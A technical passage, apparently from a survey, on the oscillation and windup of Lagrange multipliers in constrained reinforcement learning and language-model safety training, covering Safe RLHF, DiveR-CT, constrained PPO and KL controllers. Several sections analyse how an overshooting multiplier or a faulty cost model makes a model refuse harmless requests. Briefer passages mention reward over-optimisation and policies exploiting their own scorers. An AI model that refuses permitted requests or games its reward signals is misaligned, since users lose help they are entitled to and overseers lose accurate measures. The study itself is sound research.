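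The multiplier rule itself makes the average comply. After each update, $\lambda$ is at least its old value plus $\eta$ times the violation, because the cut-off at zero can only raise it. Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(J_C(\pi_t) - d\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\, T} .$$

If $\lambda$ starts at zero and never exceeds 10, and $\eta$ is 0.01, the average violation is at most 1 contact after 1,000 updates and 0.1 after 10,000. This bound holds however widely the individual policies oscillate.

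Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that mixtures are impractical because the designer has to store every policy and the constraint holds only on average over the random choice of policy. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute. When Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) tried this in *ReLOAD* on a task with only two states, the averaged network did not converge.

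The same researchers trained a simulated walker under a limit on its height. Individual runs swung between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground, although the average over several runs looked stable. In a game of catching falling balls, they limited the time the paddle could spend on the left. With ordinary training, the paddle alternated between catching the balls but spending too long on the left, and leaving every ball that fell there uncaught.

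### Error cancellation

Theorists often judge a learning method by its regret, the sum of its errors over all episodes. For a constraint, the usual sum is $\sum_k (J_C(\pi_k) - d)$, in which an overcautious episode offsets an unsafe one. This is error cancellation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this sum weak regret and replace it with strong regret, which counts only the positive parts:

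$$\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; J^* - J(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

Over 1,000 episodes, the alternating robot has a weak regret of 0 and a strong regret of 500 × 25 = 12,500.

The sum for return is close to the depth test for a transient collapse, since it adds up shortfalls below $J^*$ without offsetting them by returns above it. A bound on this sum therefore limits the total depth of all collapses in a run plus the ordinary shortfall at the start of training.

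Müller and colleagues prove that both sums grow no faster than about $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes, so the share of episodes that break the limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero. But the bound is weak, because halving the average error it guarantees takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes.

They also ran simulations in a small random environment where reward and constraint conflicted. The ordinary method never stopped breaking its limit, although its weak regret was better. Changing the learning rate altered the speed of the swings but not their size. Their own method damped the swings, but they tuned its settings by hand because the theoretical settings would have needed a very long run to show any benefit.

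### The bilinear game

Moskovitz and colleagues' two-state task shows where endless oscillation comes from. At each step, the agent chooses between an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of cost, and an action that brings neither. It may choose the costly action at most half the time. If it does so with probability $p$, the Lagrangian is

$$L = p - \lambda\bigl(p - \tfrac12\bigr) = \tfrac12 + xy, \qquad x = p - \tfrac12, \quad y = 1 - \lambda .$$

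The correct multiplier is $\lambda = 1$, at which $L$ equals ½ for every $p$, so fixing $\lambda$ there would give the agent no reason to settle on $p = ½$. The return-cost frontier is a straight line segment, so the best choice jumps from always taking the costly action to never taking it as $\lambda$ rises past 1.

What remains is the bilinear game, in which the policy raises $xy$ by changing $x$ and the multiplier lowers it by changing $y$. With step size $\alpha$ and a coefficient $\sigma$ for the strength of the coupling (1 in this task), simultaneous updates are

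$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\sigma\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha\sigma\, x_t .$$

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that this rule has eigenvalues $1 \pm i\alpha\sigma$. The imaginary part rotates the point $(x, y)$ around the solution at zero. Each eigenvalue has size $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, which is greater than 1, so the point also moves away from the solution. At $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, a full turn takes 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. In the two-state task, $p$ must stay between 0 and 1, so the agent ends up swinging between always and never taking the costly action.

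Alternating updates use the new $x$ when they change $y$. This keeps $x^2 + \alpha\sigma xy + y^2$ constant, so at $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$ the distance to the solution stays within about 5% of its starting value. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that such updates remain bounded if the step size is not too large. They never reach the solution on their own, but *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) proves that they converge at an exponential rate with a well-chosen negative momentum.

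Even the average may not converge. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that it converges under alternating updates but diverges under simultaneous ones. With simultaneous updates at $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, the average after 1,000 steps is 1.4 times as far from the solution as the starting point. The guarantee for mixtures therefore depends on keeping the multiplier bounded and the steps small.

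### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. This adds the latest change in the gradient, on the assumption that the next change will be similar. In the bilinear game, the gradient is always at right angles to the direction to the solution, and the correction turns the update towards the solution. With $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, the distance to the solution falls to about 0.6% of its initial value after 1,000 steps.

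Both players have to be optimistic, because Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some games one optimistic player and one ordinary player never converge. This matters for multiplier controllers because PI control with equal gains is an optimistic update of the multiplier alone. In the bilinear game, its damping roughly cancels the outward drift, so the iterates keep circling. Making the proportional gain clearly larger than the integral gain makes the damping stronger than the drift, which fits Sohrabi and colleagues' finding that large proportional gains work best.

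When a neural network is trained, successive gradients come from different batches of experience, so the difference between them reflects the data as well as the change in the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues' method, ReLOAD, therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the same samples. They tested it on five simulated-robot tasks, chosen because ordinary training oscillates on them. The score was reward minus a penalty for violations, and ReLOAD finished with a higher average than ordinary multipliers, fixed multipliers and PID control. The walker learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfied both the task and the height limit.

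### Regularisation

Regularisation makes the policy and the multiplier resist extremes. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the objective and make the multiplier leak:

$$\lambda \leftarrow (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound as before. The entropy bonus removes the jump in the two-state task. The best probability becomes $p = 1/(1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\tau})$, so with $\tau = 0.1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers $p$ from 0.73 to 0.27 rather than from 1 to 0. The leak makes old violations fade, which also limits windup.

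The drawback of a leaking multiplier is that training settles on a slightly wrong answer. The multiplier holds steady at a positive value only if the violation equals $\tau\lambda$. In the worked example of minimising $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$, a leak with $\tau = 0.1$ makes $x$ settle at 1.18 instead of 1. Ding and colleagues show that a designer can remove the violation by training with a slightly stricter limit.

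A smaller $\tau$ gives a more accurate answer but less damping. The table shows the distance from the solution in the bilinear game, relative to its initial value, after 1,000 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$. In the regularised rows, both variables have the same leak.

| Update | Relative distance |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 |
| Alternating | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Optimistic on both sides | 0.006 |
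| Simultaneous, regularised with $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.007 |
| Simultaneous, regularised with $\tau = 0.01$ | 54 |

With $\tau = 0.01$, the step size must be roughly five times smaller before the swings shrink at all. High accuracy requires weak regularisation, which requires small steps, so the proofs for regularised methods give slow rates.

### Dual descent

Dual descent removes the policy's delay by using an inner loop to train the policy until it is nearly optimal for the current $\lambda$ before each multiplier step. In the worked example, $x$ always equals $3 - \lambda$, so the multiplier rule becomes $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(2 - \lambda)$. For any $\eta$ up to 1, $\lambda$ rises to 2 without overshooting, and the loss never exceeds the 2 that the constraint requires.

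The method still needs an entropy bonus, because without one the two-state agent would jump between extremes at $\lambda = 1$. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every change in $\lambda$ requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

Lu and colleagues show that a single policy update per multiplier step can replace the inner loop. If $\lambda$ changes slowly enough, the best policy for it hardly changes between steps, so one update from the previous policy is enough to track it. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ updates. If the initial policy is already close to the best one for the initial $\lambda$, the tracking error stays small throughout, and $n$ policy updates per multiplier step reduce the total to order $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^n}$. This is $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ for one update per step and $1/\epsilon^{2.75}$ for two, and it approaches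 the $1/\epsilon^2$ of full dual descent as $n$ grows.

### Assumptions and rates

These rates apply to tabular policies with exact gradients. A tabular policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state. The last column omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main restrictions | Updates for error $\epsilon$ | Extra work to halve $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One constraint | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 times |
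| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | One constraint; unique optimal pattern of state visits; every state a possible start | $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$, times a constant that depends on the problem | Very little |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, optimistic | Optimises visit frequencies, not the policy directly | No rate given | Unknown |
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | Episodes of fixed length | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times |
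| Lu and colleagues, inner loop | Accurate solution for every $\lambda$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update | None of the above | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update | Accurate solution for the first $\lambda$ only | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |

Ding and colleagues' optimistic method looks fastest by far, but Lu and colleagues note that the constant in its guarantee may be unbounded. The proofs also all assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy keep its cost strictly below the limit. When costs cannot be negative, no policy can go below a limit of zero, so the proofs do not cover the strictest constraints.

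Lu and colleagues' main advance is combining a good convergence rate with weak assumptions. Their method handles several constraints and does not require every state to be a possible starting state. They list that requirement for Ding and colleagues' regularised method, but Ding and colleagues write that their method does not need it. In a tabular test with settings tuned by grid search, Lu and colleagues' method reached the optimum and the constraint limit faster than five other methods and did not oscillate.

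Two features make the guarantee less useful for avoiding a collapse. The $1/\epsilon^5$ version needs a multiplier step of order $\epsilon^4$, or about 0.0001 for an error of 0.1, and in the worked example a slow multiplier led to a long violation. The guarantee also covers a policy trained after the main loop, when the algorithm goes back to the initial policy and trains it again with the final $\lambda$ held fixed. But Ding and colleagues' guarantees cover the policy in the training loop itself.

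The count is higher when the algorithm has to explore an unknown environment. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ episodes in the tabular case if it reuses old data and $1/\epsilon^{10}$ if it does not. They put the figure for Müller and colleagues' method at $1/\epsilon^{14}$.

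### From tables to neural networks

Tabular proofs are easier because return and cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. The constrained problem therefore has no local optima worse than the global one when it is written in terms of these frequencies, though it can have many when written in terms of a neural network's parameters.

Log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features, are closer to neural networks. Lu and colleagues' $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ rate extends to them, provided the features can represent the value of every action in every state to within an error of order $\epsilon^4$. Tran and colleagues allow more general critics but keep the log-linear policy.

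The proofs cover tabular and log-linear policies, where a high multiplier $\lambda$ can make useful actions unlikely but cannot damage the features those actions depend on. A neural network learns its features, and they change as $\lambda$ rises and falls, so the proofs leave out one of the main ways a temporary loss could become permanent.

Moskovitz and colleagues say they have no theory for the network version of ReLOAD, and both Lu and colleagues and Tran and colleagues leave neural policies to future work. For language models, Li, Ju and Shroff prove that an optimistic method comes only within some distance of the optimum. The evidence for these methods in large networks is therefore experimental. A method that removes oscillation may also still perform poorly. In a small test by Ding and colleagues, PID control and their optimistic method both nearly eliminated oscillation, but PID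 finished with much less reward. All methods used the same step size, so poor tuning may explain the difference.

### The path to the last policy

Tran and colleagues stress that a last-iterate guarantee concerns the policy a run returns, not the ones before it. The worked example with $K_I = 4$ converges exactly to the constrained optimum, but its loss rises to 4.17 on the way, more than twice the optimal value of 2.

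The proofs for regularised methods do not rule out such a dip. They track the sum $\Phi$ of the policy's KL divergence from the solution and half the squared error of the multiplier. $\Phi$ can shrink while the policy gets worse, if the multiplier improves enough. Müller and colleagues bound the shortfall in return by $H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi}$ plus a small term for regularisation, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Suppose an episode has 5 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and the multiplier starts 2 away from its correct value. Then $\Phi$ is at least 2 and the bound is at least 22, although the shortfall cannot exceed 5. The bound does not exclude a total loss of return until $\Phi$ falls below 0.1.

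A bound on strong regret applies to training as a whole but doesn't guarantee a good final policy, because it permits occasional bad policies and the last one may be among them. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) provides both kinds of guarantee for tabular policies. Its method trains with a limit stricter than the real one, by a margin that shrinks over time, and the total violation hardly grows with the number of episodes. The stricter limit reduces return, since the bound on the shortfall below $J^*$ includes a term proportional to the margin.

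## Learned multipliers in language-model training

The evidence for damping the multiplier in large language models comes from training runs rather than proofs. Researchers have used learned multipliers to keep responses harmless or readable, or to hold a score at a target, while the model improves at something else. In safety training, a multiplier that grows too large can make a model refuse requests it should answer.

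### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the multiplier to training from human feedback. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model learned to give unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

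The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but this is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. Since costs can be negative, $\lambda$ can fall even when the limit is 0, unlike in the robot tasks. But averaging lets safe responses offset harmful ones. A response with a cost of 6 and two with costs of −3 average 0, so training can meet the limit partly by making safe responses even more cautious.

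The policy's objective is reward minus weighted cost, divided by $1+\lambda$, as in Stooke and colleagues' robot experiments. The KL penalty and a supervised loss on ordinary instruction data keep their strength as $\lambda$ changes. The researchers add half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so its total weight is always $\beta/2$, or 0.05 in their runs. The supervised loss has a weight of 8 in the first round of training, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. At $\lambda = 4$, the reward has a fifth of its full weight, so both terms are five times as strong relative to it as at $\lambda = 0$. Both keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, which probably makes any temporary capability loss less severe.

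Three rounds of training of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, cut its share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise comparisons). The researchers compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier.

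The paper plots $\lambda$ and the average cost during the first round, and describes $\lambda$ as smaller once the model meets the limit. It reports helpfulness and harmlessness only at the end of each round, so these results would not show a loss of helpfulness that reversed within a round.

### A multiplier that speeds up as it grows

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive:

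$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, v_k ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $v_k$ is the average cost minus the limit. When the steps are small, $\lambda$ changes by about $\alpha\lambda^2 v$ per update. The multiplier's effective speed is therefore 25 times as high at $\lambda = 5$ as at $\lambda = 1$, and a step size that is safe for a loose limit may cause oscillation under a strict one.

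The first round used $\alpha = 0.01$ and an initial $\lambda$ of 1. If the average cost stayed 5 above the limit with these settings, $\lambda$ would double in 11 updates and pass 5 after six more. If the cost then stayed 5 below the limit, $\lambda$ would return to 1 in about 16 updates but take about 180 more to fall to 0.1.

The same equation implies that $1/\lambda$ changes by about $-\alpha v$ per update, so $1/\lambda$ keeps a running total of how far the model has stayed within the constraint. A model that complies for a long time builds up a large total, which later violations must cancel before the penalty regains its strength. This is windup at the lower bound, which the ordinary rule avoids. In the example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 back to 1 takes another 180 updates at a violation of 5.

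Safe RLHF also estimates the violation from a moving average of the cost model's scores, and the resulting delay weakens the damping further.

### Refusals as lost capability

Dai, Pan and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe and still be unhelpful. Li and colleagues give a closed form for the best policy at a fixed multiplier, which shows how strongly a model's refusals depend on $\lambda$. The policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the response's penalised score divided by the KL coefficient. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer or refuse, and answering earns 1 more unit of reward. Answering also has a higher cost than refusing, by 5 units for a harmful request and by 0.3 for a harmless request on a sensitive subject. With Safe RLHF's scaling and KL coefficient, and leaving out the supervised loss, the probabilities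 of answering are as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 93.5% |
| 4.5 | under 0.1% | 21.9% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 2.6% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 4.5 barely changes how the model responds to harmful requests, but it stops the model from answering most harmless ones. This would meet the three tests for a transient collapse if helpfulness dropped below the constrained optimum, $\lambda$ later fell, and the model started answering harmless requests again.

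A faulty cost model can also cause refusals that persist after $\lambda$ settles. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. On a scale where 1 is unsafe, it gave 0.80 to a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal that contained the words "dangerous and unethical". The paper's new cost model scored them 0.05 and 0.35.

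Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on rankings. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the ranking loss still pushes the less safe one towards a higher cost. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. In Dai, Pan and colleagues' own tests, their cost model classified 95.6% of responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two.

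To tell whether a model refuses harmless prompts because $\lambda$ overshot or because the cost model is faulty, researchers would have to test saved checkpoints on the same prompts before, during and after a peak in $\lambda$. Refusals caused by overshoot should become rarer as $\lambda$ falls, while those caused by a faulty cost model should persist even at the correct multiplier.

### Waves in cost and multiplier

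The clearest published swings are in *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a GPT-2 model to write test prompts for another language model and rewarded it for variety. One constraint set a minimum average classifier score of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and another required readable text. Each constraint had its own multiplier, updated by the same logarithmic rule as in Safe RLHF.

The cost for the first constraint rose and fell in waves, and its multiplier followed with a slight delay, as in Stooke and colleagues' robot experiments. The readability multiplier had smaller waves. Stricter thresholds led to higher multipliers on average. The researchers infer from the waves that small changes to the model's parameters can move it across the limit.

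$\lambda$ saturated early in training. The untrained model almost never satisfied the classifier, and with the paper's step size of 0.2, a shortfall of 0.9 would take $\lambda$ from 1 to its maximum of 10 in about six updates. In the run that the paper plots in detail, $\lambda$ rose quickly to its maximum and was outside the plotted range for roughly the first 200 of 2,000 steps. The method rescales its objective much as Safe RLHF does, so the reward for variety had at most an eleventh of the total weight while $\lambda$ was at 10.

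The waves do not show up in averages over the whole run. Over the run, the classifier accepted 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9% of outputs for required scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This is expected from the guarantee for mixture policies.

Zhao and colleagues consider the oscillations useful because they wanted the prompts generated during training, not the final model. They believe that each swing works like a small reset that pushes the model towards new subjects. A model meant for deployment does not benefit this way, because users receive the model from only one point in the oscillation. The experiment is good evidence that a language model's multiplier can oscillate and lag behind its cost. It does not establish a temporary collapse, because the main variety scores cover the output of entire runs and would not show a dip at one stage.

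### A multiplier that stayed high too long

Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and others proposed in 2023, uses a multiplier against reward over-optimisation. The designer first finds the reward-model score beyond which real quality starts to fall. Training then keeps the model as close as possible to the reference model while holding the score at that level. With one reward model, the signal for updating the policy is

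$$A = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda\, A_{\mathrm{reward}},$$

where the two terms on the right measure how much an action helps the model stay near the reference and how much it raises the score. A high $\lambda$ therefore pushes the score up. If it stays high after the score has reached its target, the likely result is over-optimisation, not excessive caution.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented the method on Alpaca-7B. The original version kept $\lambda$ between −1 and 1 by passing a stored number $u$ through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. In their runs, $\lambda$ stayed high for too long after the model met the constraint and stayed low for too long after the model stopped meeting it. They attributed these delays to the slow response of tanh combined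 with a small number of training steps, and replaced tanh with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1.

This can happen because the curve is flat at its ends, so $\lambda$ responds slowly when $u$ is large, which is another form of windup. At $u = 4$, $\lambda$ is 0.999. If each update then lowers $u$ by 0.1, $\lambda$ takes about 29 updates to fall to 0.8. With a cut-off, each update would lower $\lambda$ directly by 0.1, and it would reach 0.8 in two updates.

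The method was still unstable with the cut-off. Dai, Chen and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and its scores kept changing even while the constrained score stayed near its target. Response lengths varied unpredictably, more than under any other method they tested. They attribute the instability to the Lagrangian approach, but holding an imperfect score near a target would also let the model change in ways that the score does not measure. They describe the lag but do not say how many steps it lasted.

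Few of these studies publish multiplier curves, which makes such lags hard to assess. Dai, Pan and colleagues plot $\lambda$ for one of three rounds, and Zhao and colleagues plot it for every threshold. Li and colleagues' main training plots show reward and the constraint score but not $\lambda$, although their method is meant to stabilize it.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues use optimistic updates to prevent oscillation. They first compared these with ordinary updates on a problem with two possible responses, where the model had to choose the rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The ordinary method kept oscillating, while the optimistic one converged.

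They then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size was 12 to 50 times as large. The optimistic method met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety. The optimistic method also scored better on both reward and safety in a final evaluation.

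The paper plots these results but does not give the numbers in its text. The same reward and cost models that guided training also produced the scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit them could still score well. The step sizes were chosen to make training unstable, so the test shows that optimism can stabilize such a run but does not show that it improves well-tuned training.

The experiment also differs from the proof, which covers predictive updates for both the policy and the multiplier. The experiment applies the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and trains the policy with PPO. The corrected multiplier update is in effect PI control of $\ln\lambda$ with equal gains. The correction takes almost no computation, but it amplifies noise. If successive gradients contain independent noise, the corrected gradient $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ has five times the variance of $g_t$.

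### Solving for the multiplier first

Feedback cannot cause overshoot if $\lambda$ never moves. Because the KL penalty gives the best policy for each $\lambda$ in closed form, a designer can substitute that policy into the Lagrangian and obtain a function of $\lambda$ alone:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)}{\beta}\right).$$

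This function is convex, and the value of $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimizes it is the correct multiplier. Estimating the function requires only responses from the reference model and their scores, so the designer can find $\lambda^*$ before training and then train once with $\lambda$ fixed. A 2024 method by Huang and others works this way, and Li and colleagues describe it as "one-shot" alignment.

In the worked example of minimising $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$, holding $\lambda$ at 2 gives $x = 1 + 2e^{-t}$, which approaches the limit of 1 without crossing it. An integral rule overshoots the limit from the same starting point.

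The method loses the ability to correct mistakes. Li and colleagues object that a neural network may never reach the ideal policy that the formula assumes, which would make the calculated multiplier wrong for that network. In their two-response problem, even a small error in the multiplier has a large effect. With the correct multiplier of 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy picks the rewarding response 30% of the time, as intended. It does so 76% of the time at $\lambda = 0.9$ and only 5% of the time at $\lambda = 1.1$.

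A small $\beta$ also makes $D$ hard to estimate. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another counts about 55 times as much, so a few rare responses can dominate the sample. A larger $\beta$ reduces both problems but keeps the model closer to the reference. Dual descent keeps the feedback and avoids the formula, but it takes much more computation.

### A fixed penalty that switches off

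Pandit and colleagues remove the learned multiplier and charge a fixed price for violations only:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The penalty disappears when the average cost falls below the limit, so no accumulated penalty remains to keep the model overcautious. The fixed weights in the Safe RLHF comparison, by contrast, reward further cost reductions even when the model already meets the limit.

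They prove that if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. This holds because a violation raises the objective only if it adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. The bound on $\lambda$ requires rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, but the theorem also allows rewards down to $-R_{\max}$. A violation could then gain up to $2R_{\max}$, so $\lambda$ would have to be twice as large.

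The penalty prevents windup, but it can produce repeated short collapses of its own if $\lambda$ is too large for the step size. In the worked example, any $\lambda$ above 2 puts the optimum exactly at $x = 1$. With $\lambda = 5$ and a step size of 0.1, an update from just above the limit takes $x$ to about 0.7, and it then hovers around the limit. With $\lambda = 20$, one update takes $x$ to −0.8, and it needs seven more to get back above the limit. The loss rises to 7.2 each time, compared with 2 at the optimum. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed $\lambda$ in practice and report that it keeps safety high.

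The paper criticises learned multipliers for guaranteeing safety only on average over training. Its own guarantee has the advantage of applying to a single policy, but it still concerns that policy's average cost over prompts and responses. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for the objective.

In the paper's tests, human evaluators preferred the new method in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, on ordinary prompts and prompts designed to bypass safety training. The method introduces both a new cost model and a fixed penalty, so the cost model may account for as much of the improvement as the penalty does. The new cost model's output matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time, and a more accurate cost model should reduce needless refusals whatever rule sets $\lambda$.

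## The KL penalty as constraint pressure in language-model training

Like a learned multiplier, the KL coefficient $\beta$ can overshoot, but only if the training system adjusts it automatically. Many recent systems keep $\beta$ constant or set it to zero. Their published failures have other causes, such as a penalty whose gradient points the wrong way.

### A price and a budget

A fixed $\beta$ is a fixed price. The designer decides how much reward the model must gain for each unit of KL divergence, and the divergence ends up wherever that price puts it. The alternative is to set a budget $\kappa$ for the divergence:

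$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \kappa .$$

Here $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Each divergence budget $\kappa$ has a correct value of $\beta$, just as each cost limit has a correct value of $\lambda$. An automatic rule can search for that $\beta$ by comparing the measured divergence with $\kappa$.

Suppose a question has one correct answer, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.1. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. As in the earlier example of refusals, the best policy weights the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

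$$p = \frac{0.1\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.1\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.9} .$$

The table also gives the divergence from the reference model in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the correct answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 17% | 0.02 |

Doubling $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers accuracy by 36 percentage points, to 58%. Whether this counts as excess pressure depends on the KL budget. With a budget of 1.96 nats, the correct coefficient is 0.2, so a model at $\beta = 0.4$ is more restrained than necessary. If the budget is only 0.69 nats, 0.4 is correct and 58% is the best accuracy available. A designer who fixes $\beta$ never states a budget, so the model can only be compared with the optimum of the penalised objective.

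### Two adaptive controllers

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO with two ways to keep updates small. One clips the objective so that the policy gains nothing from changing too far in one update. The other is a KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the divergence $d$ between the old policy and the new one and compares it with a target:

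$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta/2 & \text{if } d < d_{\text{targ}}/1.5 \\ 2\beta & \text{if } d > 1.5\, d_{\text{targ}} \\ \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On seven simulated-robot tasks, the best setting of the adaptive KL penalty averaged 0.74 and the best clipped version averaged 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The clipped version became the standard form of PPO.

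This controller limits how far the policy moves in one update. The policy it compares against also changes during training, so a large $\beta$ slows learning but does not tie the model to a fixed starting point.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adapted the idea to a fixed reference model. Their rule is

$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL},t} - \kappa}{\kappa},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t),$$

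where the clip function cuts off values outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. One batch can therefore change $\beta$ by at most 2%. Doubling it takes at least 35 batches, and halving it takes about as long.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space, but the error sets the *change* in $\ln \beta$, not its level. Adding up the changes gives approximately

$$\ln \beta_t \approx \ln \beta_0 + 0.1 \sum_{s<t} e_s .$$

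This rule is integral control of $\ln \beta$, with the same lag that makes $\lambda$ overshoot. Clipping also makes it resemble a switch, since a divergence 20% over target raises $\beta$ as fast as one 200% over target. The 2% cap limits how fast surplus pressure can build up, but also how fast the controller can remove it.

### An overshoot in the example

Training starts from the reference model, so the divergence starts at zero, below any target. The controller therefore lowers $\beta$ at first, whereas a multiplier on cost usually starts by rising.

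To see what follows, set a target of 0.69 nats in the example and start $\beta$ at its correct value of 0.4. Let $\theta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, above the reference model's. At the optimum for a given $\beta$, $\theta$ equals $1/\beta$. Suppose that each batch changes the policy by

$$\Delta\theta = 0.05\,(1 - \beta\theta) .$$

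The reward pushes $\theta$ up at a constant rate, and the penalty pulls it back harder the further it has moved. A run with Ziegler and colleagues' controller goes roughly as follows.

| Batch | $\beta$ | Correct answers | KL (nats) | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10% | 0 | Training starts at the reference model |
| 65 | 0.11 | 58% | 0.69 | KL reaches the target and $\beta$ is at its lowest |
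| 115 | 0.28 | 79% | 1.32 | KL is furthest over the target |
| 160 | 0.67 | 58% | 0.69 | KL returns to the target and $\beta$ peaks |
| 185 | 0.47 | 49% | 0.48 | Accuracy is at its lowest |
| 220 | 0.28 | 58% | 0.69 | Accuracy recovers |

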